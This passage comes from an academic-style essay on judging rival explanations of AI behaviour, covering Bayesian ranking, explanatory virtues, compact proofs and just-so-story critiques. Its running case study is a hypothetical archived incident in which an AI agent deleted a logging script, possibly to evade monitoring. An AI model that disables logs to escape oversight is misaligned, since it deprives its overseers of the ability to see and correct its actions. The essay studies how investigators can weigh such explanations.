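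Some scoring methods only partly penalise flexibility. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) tests whether language models combine information as a Bayesian would when they estimate quantities such as distances in a maze. It compares the best-scoring Bayesian account with the best-scoring non-Bayesian one, but some variants exist only on the Bayesian side, so that side has more chances to fit the data. AIC penalises each variant's parameters but not the number of variants tried, whereas a marginal likelihood for each account would average over its variants.

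### A posterior over explanations of a network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar treatment for explanations of what happens inside a network. The researcher starts with a class of admissible explanations, such as all circuits of a certain kind, and puts a prior on them. The prior can favour sparse or modular explanations, or draw on related studies. The likelihood is the probability, under each explanation, of the activations and outputs the researcher records, including those recorded after intervening on the network. Bayes' rule combines the prior and likelihood into a posterior, and the researcher reports either the whole posterior or a credible set of explanations that together hold, for instance, 95% of the probability.

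Researchers can also use the posterior to choose the next experiment, by picking the intervention they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. Often, though, no available experiment will separate the explanations, and a spread-out prior then gives a spread-out posterior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the network's internal states. A preference for simplicity may not help either. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a symmetry of the network turns one of the two simplest explanations into the other, so a prior that is unchanged by the symmetry gives them equal probability.

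The paper presents all this as future work, and the likelihood may be the hardest part to supply. A circuit that matches the network on 97 of 100 inputs has, strictly speaking, a likelihood of zero, because it rules out the other three results, so the researcher has to assume some rate of error. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) does this in a simpler setting, computing posteriors over programs that could have produced a black box's outputs and allowing for minor discrepancies.

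The failure rate that a researcher assumes for a true explanation strongly affects how far the results favour one explanation over another. Suppose one circuit fails on 3 inputs out of 100 and another on 5. If the researcher assumes that a true explanation fails 5% of the time, the results favour the first circuit by a factor of 361 (19 squared). If the researcher assumes 20%, the factor is 16 (4 squared).

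Posteriors also add up to 1 however badly every explanation fits, even for a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also recommends reporting the size of the best explanation's error and running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. Twenty such versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level. If the analysis finds equally good explanations of the randomised networks, it would have produced one even if the original network had learned nothing.

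### How far the ranking restates the prior

Critics object that a Bayesian ranking may only repeat the investigator's prior beliefs. This is largely true for zeal and evasion, since the investigator thought zeal 7 times as probable as evasion before reading the transcript and 6.3 times as probable afterwards. But the evidence reversed the order of zeal and confusion. The investigator first thought confusion 1.7 times as probable as zeal, then thought zeal 2.6 times as probable as confusion. Anyone who initially thought confusion less than 4.5 times as probable as zeal would also have ended up thinking zeal more probable.

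The usual reply to the objection is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other priors. The table below varies the prior for evasion and divides the remaining probability between confusion and zeal in their original proportion.

| Prior for evasion | Posterior: confusion | Posterior: zeal | Posterior: evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
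| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Evasion becomes more probable than zeal when its prior reaches about 0.25. If everyone puts that prior between 0.01 and 0.20, they can agree that zeal is more probable, even if they disagree about whether the posterior probability of evasion is 2% or 35%. If some of them start at 0.30, the evidence doesn't settle the order, and an honest report gives the range of priors without ranking the two explanations. Some Bayesians generally rank one explanation above another only if it is more probable under every prior in a reasonable range.

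Priors matter less as evidence accumulates, provided the explanations predict different things and nobody has given the true one a prior of zero. This helps little in the archived incident, because no more evidence is coming, and it doesn't help at all with observationally equivalent explanations, because they predict the same evidence.

A better defence is to have a source for the priors, and the natural one would be incidents that investigators solved while they still had the model. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) instead uses a language model to get priors for statistical problems. The language model reads a description of the problem and proposes candidate models, and each candidate's prior is the probability that the language model proposes it. The paper then weights each candidate by its prior times its marginal likelihood. A prior obtained this way for incidents would probably reflect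 how often people write about evasive agents, which may be a poor guide to how often agents are evasive.

### Evidence that is already known

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a different objection in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the excess, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if E is already certain, then P(E) = 1 and P(E | A) = 1 for any explanation A that isn't already ruled out, so Bayes' rule gives

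P(A | E) = 1 × P(A) / 1 = P(A)

Evidence that is already known seems unable to raise the probability of any explanation, which is a problem for every post-hoc explanation. Once the investigator has read about the agent's deletion in the transcript, the deletion is certain whether the agent was confused, zealous or evasive.

One reply, which Colin Howson defended, is to ask how probable the evidence would have been for someone who didn't already know it. The likelihoods in the archived incident are of this kind. Glymour had already objected that this question may have no definite answer, and that without the evidence people might never have thought of the theory. The second objection applies well to post-hoc explanations, since an investigator who didn't know about the deletion would be unlikely to have set a prior on the model evading this particular logger.

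Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann offer a modified reply in *Bayesian Philosophy of Science* (2019). They read P(E | A) as the probability one should assign to E supposing that A is true, whatever one actually knows about E. This avoids having to imagine a different history of the investigation. It also suggests a way to estimate this probability for agents. One could run similar models that are known to be confused and count how often they delete such a script, which doesn't depend on what the investigator has read.

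Another reply is that people in such cases learn a new connection between the theory and the evidence. Daniel Garber argued in 1983 that Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory implied the known motion of Mercury, and that learning this could raise the theory's probability. Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) proposed a version in which the scientist learns that the theory adequately explains the evidence. This reply works best when people did not already know that the theory fitted the evidence. The colleague who built an explanation from the three facts in the transcript learned nothing on finding that it fitted them.

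The main practical danger with known evidence is counting it twice. Suppose the investigator takes priors from a survey of past incidents in which agents deleted logging scripts, and the survey attributes 33% to confusion, 39% to zeal and 28% to evasion. These priors already account for the deletion, and they match the probabilities in the archived incident after updating on the deletion but not on the other two facts. Updating them on those two facts gives the correct posterior for evasion, 0.10, whereas updating them on the whole transcript gives 0.40 because it counts the deletion again.

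## Ranking by explanatory virtues

When the likelihoods tie and nobody can defend a prior, people often ask which hypothesis explains the behaviour better. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended this practice in 1965 and named it inference to the best explanation. In one of his examples, we believe a witness when the best explanation of his testimony is that he saw what he describes, and we doubt him once we learn that he stands to gain from lying.

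Peter Lipton, who wrote the standard book on inference to the best explanation, distinguished the most likely explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. "The agent deleted the script because it tends to delete such scripts" is quite likely, but it explains almost nothing. Telling investigators to accept the most likely explanation doesn't help them, because they are trying to find out which one that is. Inference to the best explanation therefore depends on the stronger claim that an explanation's loveliness is a guide to how likely it is.

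The main argument for ranking explanations by their virtues is that it is unavoidable. Any body of evidence fits indefinitely many explanations, so anyone who believes more than what was observed must prefer some of them on other grounds. Scientists do this all the time, often successfully. The argument shows that people need some such preference, but not that any particular preference leads to the truth.

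### A list of virtues with formulas

*Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, turns loveliness into a list of measurable virtues. The list draws on Bayesian accounts of explanation, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between scientific theories, the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch, and the nomological tradition of Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in which a good explanation appeals to general laws.

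Write A for an explanation, E for all the evidence, and E₁ to Eₙ for the separate items of evidence. The accuracy of A is its likelihood:

accuracy(A) = P(E | A)

Precision measures how narrow A's predictions are, whether or not they come true:

precision(A) = the average of log P(E′ | A) over every body of evidence E′ that could turn up if A is true

An explanation that allows only one outcome has the maximum precision, zero bits. One that spreads its probability evenly over eight outcomes has a precision of −3 bits.

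Co-explanation measures how much better A predicts the items together than it would if they were unconnected:

co-explanation(A) = log [P(E | A) / (P(E₁ | A) × … × P(Eₙ | A))]

Suppose two copies of an agent each delete a log. One explanation is that a flaw in training gave the habit of deleting logs to either both copies or neither, with equal probability. Another is that each copy independently had a 1/2 chance of deleting its log. Each deletion has a probability of 1/2 under both explanations, but the probability that both copies delete their logs is 1/2 under the first and 1/4 under the second. The shared-flaw explanation therefore has 1 bit of co-explanation, while the independent-chances explanation has 0.

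Unification is the same quantity averaged over evidence that might have turned up:

unification(A) = the average of co-explanation(A) over every E′ that could turn up if A is true

It measures how far A connects different observations in general, including ones that nobody has made.

From Deutsch comes the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. The framework scores an explanation by

hv(A) = log P(E | A) − k(A)

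where k(A) is some measure of A's complexity. A is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise this score, so that every change either harms the fit or adds more complexity than the fit repays. Deutsch's example is the Greek myth that winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth makes a prediction, that winter comes everywhere at once, which the Australian seasons refute. But a storyteller could replace Demeter with another goddess without changing any prediction. Changing the tilt of the Earth's axis would change the seasons that the modern explanation predicts.

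The colleague's tailored explanation attributes the archived incident to a fixed aim of deleting this script, sparing the other files and mentioning the deletion. It fits perfectly, and reversing any of these details would ruin the fit. If the colleague drops the clause about the other files and gives their being spared an even chance, the fit worsens by only 1 bit. Stating that clause in English takes far more than 1 bit, so dropping it raises the score. The tailored explanation therefore fails the test if k measures length in English. With a code that uses exactly 1 bit for each detail, the edit would leave the score unchanged.

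Most of these formulas restate parts of a Bayesian calculation, and hv is the total description length with its sign reversed. Other virtues on the list, such as fruitfulness and simplicity, go beyond that calculation. Fruitfulness is the probability that A assigns to evidence nobody had when A was proposed. Simplicity can be measured in several ways, including by the number of entities an explanation mentions or the length of the shortest program that generates it. The paper calls the choice between these measures an open question. It names simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness as the most important virtues. An archived incident will produce no new evidence, so nobody can check the fruitfulness of its explanations.

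### What the framework admits

The framework ranks only explanations that meet four conditions. They must concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and yield testable predictions. The last condition excludes vague explanations such as "the agent was misaligned".

It is less clear whether confusion, zeal and evasion qualify as explanations. Each predicts what the agent would have done if the script had carried a different label, so they qualify if it is enough that a test was once possible, but not if someone must be able to run it today. Either way, they arguably fail the causal condition, because none traces steps through the network. An investigator can still use the virtues to compare them, but that goes beyond what Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose.

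Observationally equivalent explanations can meet all four conditions. Each makes predictions that could turn out false, even though no result could refute one without refuting the other. The framework's falsifiability requirement excludes vague explanations but can't separate equivalent ones, so the framework would rank those by simplicity or another virtue that doesn't depend on data.

*Evaluating Explanations* also rates four methods for studying networks by the virtues each one rewards. Clustering sorts inputs or internal activations into groups and uses a typical member of each to represent the rest. It is falsifiable, and fewer clusters make it simpler, but it is inaccurate for complex models and does not trace causal steps.

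Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. According to the paper, they have some co-explanation, because one dictionary explains many activations. But they may be easy to vary, since some features barely affect the model's output and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary. By choosing features by description length instead of the number active at once, researchers got a principled way to set the dictionary's size.

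Circuits do well on causal detail and falsifiability. They do poorly on unification because researchers mostly study them one at a time and have no general laws about which circuits to expect. Compact proofs, which score explanations produced by other methods, get the most favourable rating. This rating isn't independent, since Jaburi also co-wrote the study that used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks.

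### One task and three accounts

The networks in that study learn to combine reorderings of five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, which form the group S₅. Given two of them, the network must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. A network with one hidden layer can learn to get all 14,400 possible pairs right.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that such networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each reordering so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined reordering. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them in its hidden layer. It then multiplies the product by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The sum is largest for the correct answer, because the product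 and the inverse cancel to leave the identity matrix.

The evidence for this account looked strong. Just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores, and removing the rest did not hurt its performance. Removing the main matrix product from the hidden layer raised the network's loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 that random guessing would give.

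Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that neurons sort reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all the reorderings that send object 1 to position 5. A neuron adds one number for the first input to another for the second, and the two cancel when the combined reordering belongs to the neuron's class. So if the neuron fires, the answer is outside that class. There are 25 such classes, one for each pairing of object and position, and together they are enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings.

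Stander and colleagues also backed their account with causal experiments, intervening on the network and observing its performance. It took extensive effort to understand why the two teams disagreed, and they warned that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) gave a third account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. In the main representation, the matrices shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. When it adds up their contributions, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how that candidate differs from the correct one. So if a network works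 exactly like this and gets one input right, it must get every input right.

The third account also explains why, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs a set of only 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. This is a gain in co-explanation, since one structure accounts for both how the networks compute and which representations they tend to learn.

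### Scoring the accounts with compact proofs

A compact proof turns an explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*). A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a percentage that the network's true accuracy can't fall below. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a false explanation can lower the percentage but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

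Without an explanation, the verifier can either run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, or return a lower bound of 0%, which takes none. A good explanation lets it prove a higher bound with less computation than running every input. In the version that Wu and colleagues used, the verifier first builds an idealised network that matches the explanation exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above the others, and how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds the possible difference, the real network must also be right.

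Gross and colleagues measured the trade-off between how much computation a proof takes and how tight its accuracy guarantee is, using 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers. Running every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of their explanation took 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95.31%. A proof that relied on more of the explanation took 2²¹ operations and guaranteed only 70.2%.

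The guarantee weakens because it has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained errors in different parts of the network might all push towards the wrong answer, even if they mostly cancel in practice. When Gross and colleagues simplified several connected parts separately, the worst-case error grew so large that the guarantee was worthless. They consider this the main obstacle to using the method more widely.

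Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks on S₅. Running every input confirmed that all of them were 100% accurate and took 2.20 seconds on average. Proofs based on the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy. Proofs based on the vector account took 0.75 seconds on average and gave an average lower bound of 50.4%. The bound was near 100% for about half the networks and near zero for the rest. Inspection showed that 55 of the 100 networks had the structure that the vector account describes, and their average bound was 91.7%. The earlier accounts alone gave no useful guarantee. The matrix account treats the multiplication inside the hidden layer as a black box, which gives a verifier little information to use in a proof.

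Wu and colleagues don't treat the 0% for cosets as a refutation. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves choices, and theirs may have been needlessly pessimistic. The neurons in all 100 networks had the properties that both earlier teams had described. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that the explanation is incomplete or the verifier is crude.

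Causal experiments had the opposite weakness in this case. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that could not have been working by cosets, and got results in the same direction. Interventions give an explanation little support if they would come out much the same whether or not it is true.

The case offers only limited support for ranking by virtues when no more evidence is available, because Wu and colleagues could still examine the model's weights. They used failed proofs to find gaps in their understanding. Because they required an explanation that was both accurate and compact, they went back to the network and found structure that others had missed. An investigator with only a transcript can set the same requirement but cannot search the network for the missing structure.

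The following year, *Evaluating Explanations* opened by giving this dispute as the reason agreed criteria are needed. It reports that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models. It cites forthcoming work by Jaburi, Gross and others, who fine-tune networks to match explanations of them, as a step towards proofs on a larger scale.

### Whether extra credit is coherent

Bas van Fraassen raised a more basic objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He argued that someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then gives extra probability to the best explanation will accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

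Good's die gives a simple version. A gambler thinks the die equally likely to be fair or loaded, and a loaded die shows a six one third of the time. After a six, Bayes' rule puts the probability of loading at 2/3. But the gambler's policy is to reward loading for explaining the six so well, and to raise its probability to 0.8. A bookmaker who knows this policy offers three deals:

- Before the roll, the gambler sells the bookmaker a ticket for £40 that pays £60 if the die is loaded. The sale is void unless the die shows a six. The price is fair at a probability of 2/3.
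- Also before the roll, the gambler takes a side bet that wins £6 on a six and loses £2 on anything else. This is fair too, since the gambler gives a six an overall probability of 1/4.
- If the die shows a six, the gambler buys the ticket back for £48, which is fair at a probability of 0.8.

On a six, the gambler loses £8 on the ticket and wins £6 on the side bet. On any other number, the sale is void and the side bet costs £2. The gambler is £2 worse off either way.

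The trick exposes a real inconsistency, even though it works only against a policy that someone knows in advance and investigators don't usually bet with bookmakers. Before the roll, the gambler thinks £40 will be a fair price for the ticket if a six comes up. After a six comes up, the gambler thinks the fair price is £48, although nothing else has changed.

Lipton replied that explanatory virtues can guide people in choosing the priors and likelihoods that go into Bayes' rule, so they needn't be a bonus on top of it. If the gambler has good reason to think that loading better explains how such dice behave, the prior for loading could be 2/3. A six then raises it to 0.8, and the bookmaker can't profit. But the credit for loading now applies before the roll, so the gambler must also keep it if the die shows a two.

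Leah Henderson argued in 2014 that Bayesians may not need to consult the virtues when they assign probabilities, because the better explanation will often get the higher probability if they assign them for independent reasons. The penalty for flexibility is one example.

These replies answer van Fraassen, but they give ranking by virtues a much smaller independent role. On Henderson's view, the virtues largely describe what already makes an explanation more probable under Bayes' rule. On Lipton's, they can break a tie only through the priors. An investigator who prefers the zeal explanation to the evasion explanation because it is simpler must then defend the claim that simpler explanations of agents are more often true.

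### When virtues disagree

Someone who accepts every virtue on the list still needs to know what to do when the virtues favour different explanations. The table scores the three explanations of the archived incident in bits, and higher numbers are better. Precision covers the eight ways the three facts could have turned out, and the complexity in the last row is the number of bits each explanation's prior implies.

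| | Confusion | Zeal | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (logarithm) | −6.97 | −4.80 | −4.64 |
| Precision | −1.73 | −2.41 | −2.19 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unification | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy minus complexity (hv) | −7.70 | −6.31 | −8.97 |

Evasion is the most accurate explanation, confusion is the most precise, and zeal has the best hv score. Confusion is precise because it firmly predicted that the agent would leave the script alone and clear out the other unused files, but the agent did neither. Bayes' rule doesn't reward precision separately, because a precise explanation already gains likelihood when its predictions come true and loses it when they fail. Co-explanation and unification are zero for every explanation because the investigator assumed that the three facts were independent under each one.

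An investigator can weight the virtues and add them up, but the ranking then depends on the weights. If the investigator adds precision to the logarithm of accuracy, confusion ranks above evasion once precision counts about five times as much. The transcript doesn't determine whether five is too high. Kuhn thought that scientists could share all his criteria, weigh them differently, and rationally choose different theories.

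Explanatory virtues often conflict. In compact proofs, one proof gives a guarantee of 95.31% using 2²⁵ operations and another gives 70.2% using 2²¹, and there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against computation. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that conspiracy theories are often unusually good at connecting scattered facts and fail mainly on simplicity. A record of every calculation in a network explains its output with perfect accuracy but simplifies nothing.

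The paper suggests looking for explanations on a Pareto frontier. An explanation is on the frontier if no rival is at least as good on every virtue and better on at least one. This method doesn't require weighting the virtues, but it usually leaves several explanations unranked, and the result depends on which virtues are included. If the investigator compares only accuracy and precision, evasion beats zeal on both, so zeal drops out, even though it had the highest posterior probability of the three explanations. Adding the hv score puts zeal back on the frontier.

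## The just-so-story critique

Likelihoods, posteriors and virtues can all rank one explanation first even when nobody has tested it. Critics of just-so stories object that this gives the top explanation too much credit. The investigator of the archived incident read the transcript, thought of confusion, zeal and evasion as explanations, and then judged how well each one fitted. None of the three could have failed this check, because the investigator would have dropped or adjusted any explanation that clashed with the transcript before proposing it. Yet the calculation gives zeal a probability of 0.65, which looks like a test result.

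The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, in which the elephant has a long trunk because a crocodile once pulled its nose. The best-known version of the critique comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers also try to explain the products of a long process they mostly couldn't observe.

### The charge against adaptationists

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their fellow biologists of treating almost every feature of an organism as an adaptation, something that natural selection shaped for a purpose. The title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where the dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome built this way leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between neighbouring arches. The spandrels at St Mark's are a by-product of this construction, although mosaics of the evangelists fill them so neatly that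 a visitor might think the architect designed them for the mosaics. A feature of an organism may likewise be a by-product, or the result of chance, even if the organism now makes good use of it.

Gould and Lewontin argued that adaptationists accepted this in principle but rarely acted on it. When one adaptive story failed, they tried another. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later decided that the edges kept out large particles. If adaptationists had no new story, they assumed that one existed. Two researchers looked for a link between genetic variation in deep-sea animals and the stability of the environment, found none, and concluded that different groups of animals must have different adaptive strategies. If a feature seemed badly designed, adaptationists called it the best compromise between competing demands.

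Gould and Lewontin conceded that the newer stories "may all be right". They complained that when a story failed, no one ever considered a different kind of explanation, and that biologists often accepted a story just because it was consistent with natural selection. They would have objected much less if biologists could dismiss an adaptive explanation after it failed an explicit test.

Gould and Lewontin's main example is a 1976 study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. He put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less often, their own mates; later, they attacked both less. Barash argued that a male has more to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid, when the rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males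 might have recognised the dummy from the first time. Barash could have checked by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't.

Other researchers then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, and the males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement females might be scarce in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another. They added that both sets of results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory was if careful study could never count against it.

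A similar pattern appears in brain research. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* discusses the idea that brain activity always keeps an exact balance between order and disorder, which would be the best state for transmitting and storing information. When evidence showed that the balance is not exact, supporters could say that the brain trades the benefits of balance against those of flexibility or stability. The paper's more modest alternative is that brain activity just avoids extremes.

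People can rescue explanations based on motive in the same way. The evasion explanation seems to predict that the agent would keep quiet about the deletion, but the agent mentioned it. Someone could argue that an evasive agent may not care much about concealment. This argument doubles the explanation's likelihood and may even be correct, but nobody would have made it if the agent had kept quiet. If the evasion explanation failed anyway, the investigator would probably look for another motive before asking whether the deletion was a by-product of a habit unrelated to logs.

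### Convincing explanations of random networks

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made the related argument that researchers studying neural networks relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and seldom stated hypotheses that a result could refute. One of their case studies is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. If the map for a photograph of a cat highlights the ears, it is natural to conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

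In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. The same happened when they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Many of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. Edges stand out to people too, so the maps looked sensible whatever the network was doing. Leavitt and Morcos also cite an experiment in which showing people saliency maps did not help them predict a network's answers, and another in which it helped only slightly.

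*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. It tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance, and did not correct for this.

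Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several of the main patterns of variation in its activations were correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The network itself had learned nothing, but different words produce different activations even in a random network, and the probe can learn which ones tend to go with praise.

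To run the comparison with randomised copies that they recommend, the researcher applies the same method to every network, scores each explanation, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (1 + number of randomised copies)

With 20 copies, a trained network passes at the 5% level only if it beats all of them, which gives p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

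Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes for sentiment, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The researchers also probed a small language model, Pythia-160m, for the latitude and longitude of named places. This time they left the model's initial word representations intact and randomised only the layers that process them. The final layers of the trained model clearly passed.

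The test therefore rules out some findings but not others. BERT's layers may still hold learned information about sentiment. Their advantage over the randomised copies tended to grow in the later layers, and a larger experiment might have found a significant difference.

The same paper lists reports that several other methods also produce plausible explanations of random networks. These methods include sparse autoencoders, searches for circuits, and causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm. If a method produces a convincing explanation of almost any network, producing one for this network is hardly evidence that the explanation is correct, because the likelihood ratio for "the method found a convincing explanation" is close to 1.

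Evolutionary biologists use a comparable baseline, the neutral null model, which assumes that a feature spread without help from selection. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* argues for its importance. Investigators could set up a baseline for verbal explanations too, without needing the retired model. They could force other agents to take a randomly chosen action partway through a task, let them carry on, and ask people who don't know about the interference to explain the action. If people find convincing motives for these actions as often as for ordinary ones, then finding a convincing motive in the archived incident is very weak evidence that the motive was real.

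### Leftovers of training

A random network is an extreme case. In a trained network, a researcher may find a structure that training did produce and still be wrong about what it does. Naomi Saphra discusses this problem in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online machine learning magazine The Gradient. She writes that Europeans believed for centuries that a cuckoo's egg honoured the bird whose nest it appeared in, because the bird could show Christian hospitality by feeding the guest ahead of her own chicks. Unless they asked how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved, people would have found it hard to see that it was tricking the host.

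Saphra uses the term "interpretability creationism" for methods that examine only the finished model and ignore how it developed. Some structures in a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having lost a function they served early in training. Others may be side effects that never had a function. Early in training, language models behave like simple models that predict each word from the few words before it, and they learn more complex linguistic patterns later. Researchers could easily mistake a remnant of the early strategy for a working part of the final one.

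Researchers usually test whether a structure in a model matters by altering the structure and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Saphra warns that this can put the network into states that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the structure normally matters. She recommends also running the same analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Developers have published checkpoints for some families of language models, including Pythia.

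Her example comes from her own research, in which she and her co-authors trained text classifiers many times from different random starting points. The resulting models fell into clusters that handled new data differently. The researchers suspected that training runs were getting trapped in separate regions, but the models in one cluster might only have been slower and would eventually have joined the better cluster. The checkpoints could have contradicted the original explanation, but they largely supported it. Models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

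Repeated runs are useful because we can't tell from a single history which of its features were accidental. Biologists get something similar when a trait evolves more than once. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* points out that walking on two legs has evolved repeatedly in other animals, including birds, and that these cases help test explanations of why humans do it.

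If the developer in the archived incident had kept checkpoints, the investigator could have checked when the habit of deleting loggers appeared. Its appearance would favour zeal if it coincided with the habit of skipping slow tests, and evasion if it came soon after the developer began using logs to penalise the agent. The timing could still be a coincidence. Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions, and the obvious one here would be to train the model again without the penalties. She also accepts that some claims need no history, such as that a certain neuron is active when a certain property is present.

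### Prediction and accommodation

In philosophy, a hypothesis accommodates a fact if someone designed it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without having been designed to. The distinction depends on how people used the evidence, so a hypothesis can predict a fact they already knew. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) gives the example of Mercury's orbit, which Einstein seemingly didn't use in constructing general relativity.

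The most extreme form of the just-so-story critique is the view that accommodated facts never support a hypothesis. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued for it on the grounds that such facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a counterexample from Colin Howson. Someone repeatedly draws tickets from an urn, finds that a certain share are black, and proposes that roughly the same share of all the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis well, even though it was derived from them.

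Deborah Mayo used a similar case to show the mistake in Giere's argument. Suppose a teacher calculates the average test score of a class. The calculation will produce a number that fits the scores, whatever they are, but a false average would not fit them. Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. By this standard, the average passes a severe test even though the teacher derived it from the data. A motive invented to fit a transcript has much weaker support, because the investigator could have found a fitting motive for almost any transcript, and the motive could fit this one and still be false.

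Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer a more limited reason to prefer predictions. Measurements contain errors, so a curve that passes through every measured point overfits, meaning that it fits the errors as well as the real pattern and will predict new points badly. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds her theory from the first part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the same data before she builds hers. If we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit.

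If we can examine both theories, this reason may disappear. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well a theory will predict new data:

AIC score = log(likelihood of the best version) − number of parameters

Once each theory has this score, it no longer matters which scientist made a prediction. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it has no safeguard against overfitting. The Bayesian penalty for flexibility also guards against overfitting.

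Explanations in words have no agreed number of parameters, so overfitting is harder to detect. In the archived incident, the agent might have left the other unused files alone by chance and might have deleted them in a second run, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. If so, the colleague who proposed a fixed aim of sparing those files fitted the explanation to an accident.

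John Worrall argues, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that when scientists use evidence to fill in a detail of a theory, the evidence supports the detailed version only if the theory's core already has independent support. This applies to attempts to rescue the evasion explanation. The mention in the summary may show that if the agent was evasive, it must have been bold, but showing that doesn't support the claim that the agent was evasive.

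A successful prediction can also be evidence that the person who made it has a reliable method. Patrick Maher imagines someone who correctly calls 99 coin flips in advance and then predicts the 100th. The chance of guessing 99 flips is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so we should suspect a reliable method even if we initially thought such methods extremely rare. Someone who recited the 99 results after watching the flips would give us no reason to suspect one. Similarly, if an investigator's explanations of other incidents correctly predicted what happened in reruns, we should put more trust in their explanation of an incident that nobody can rerun.

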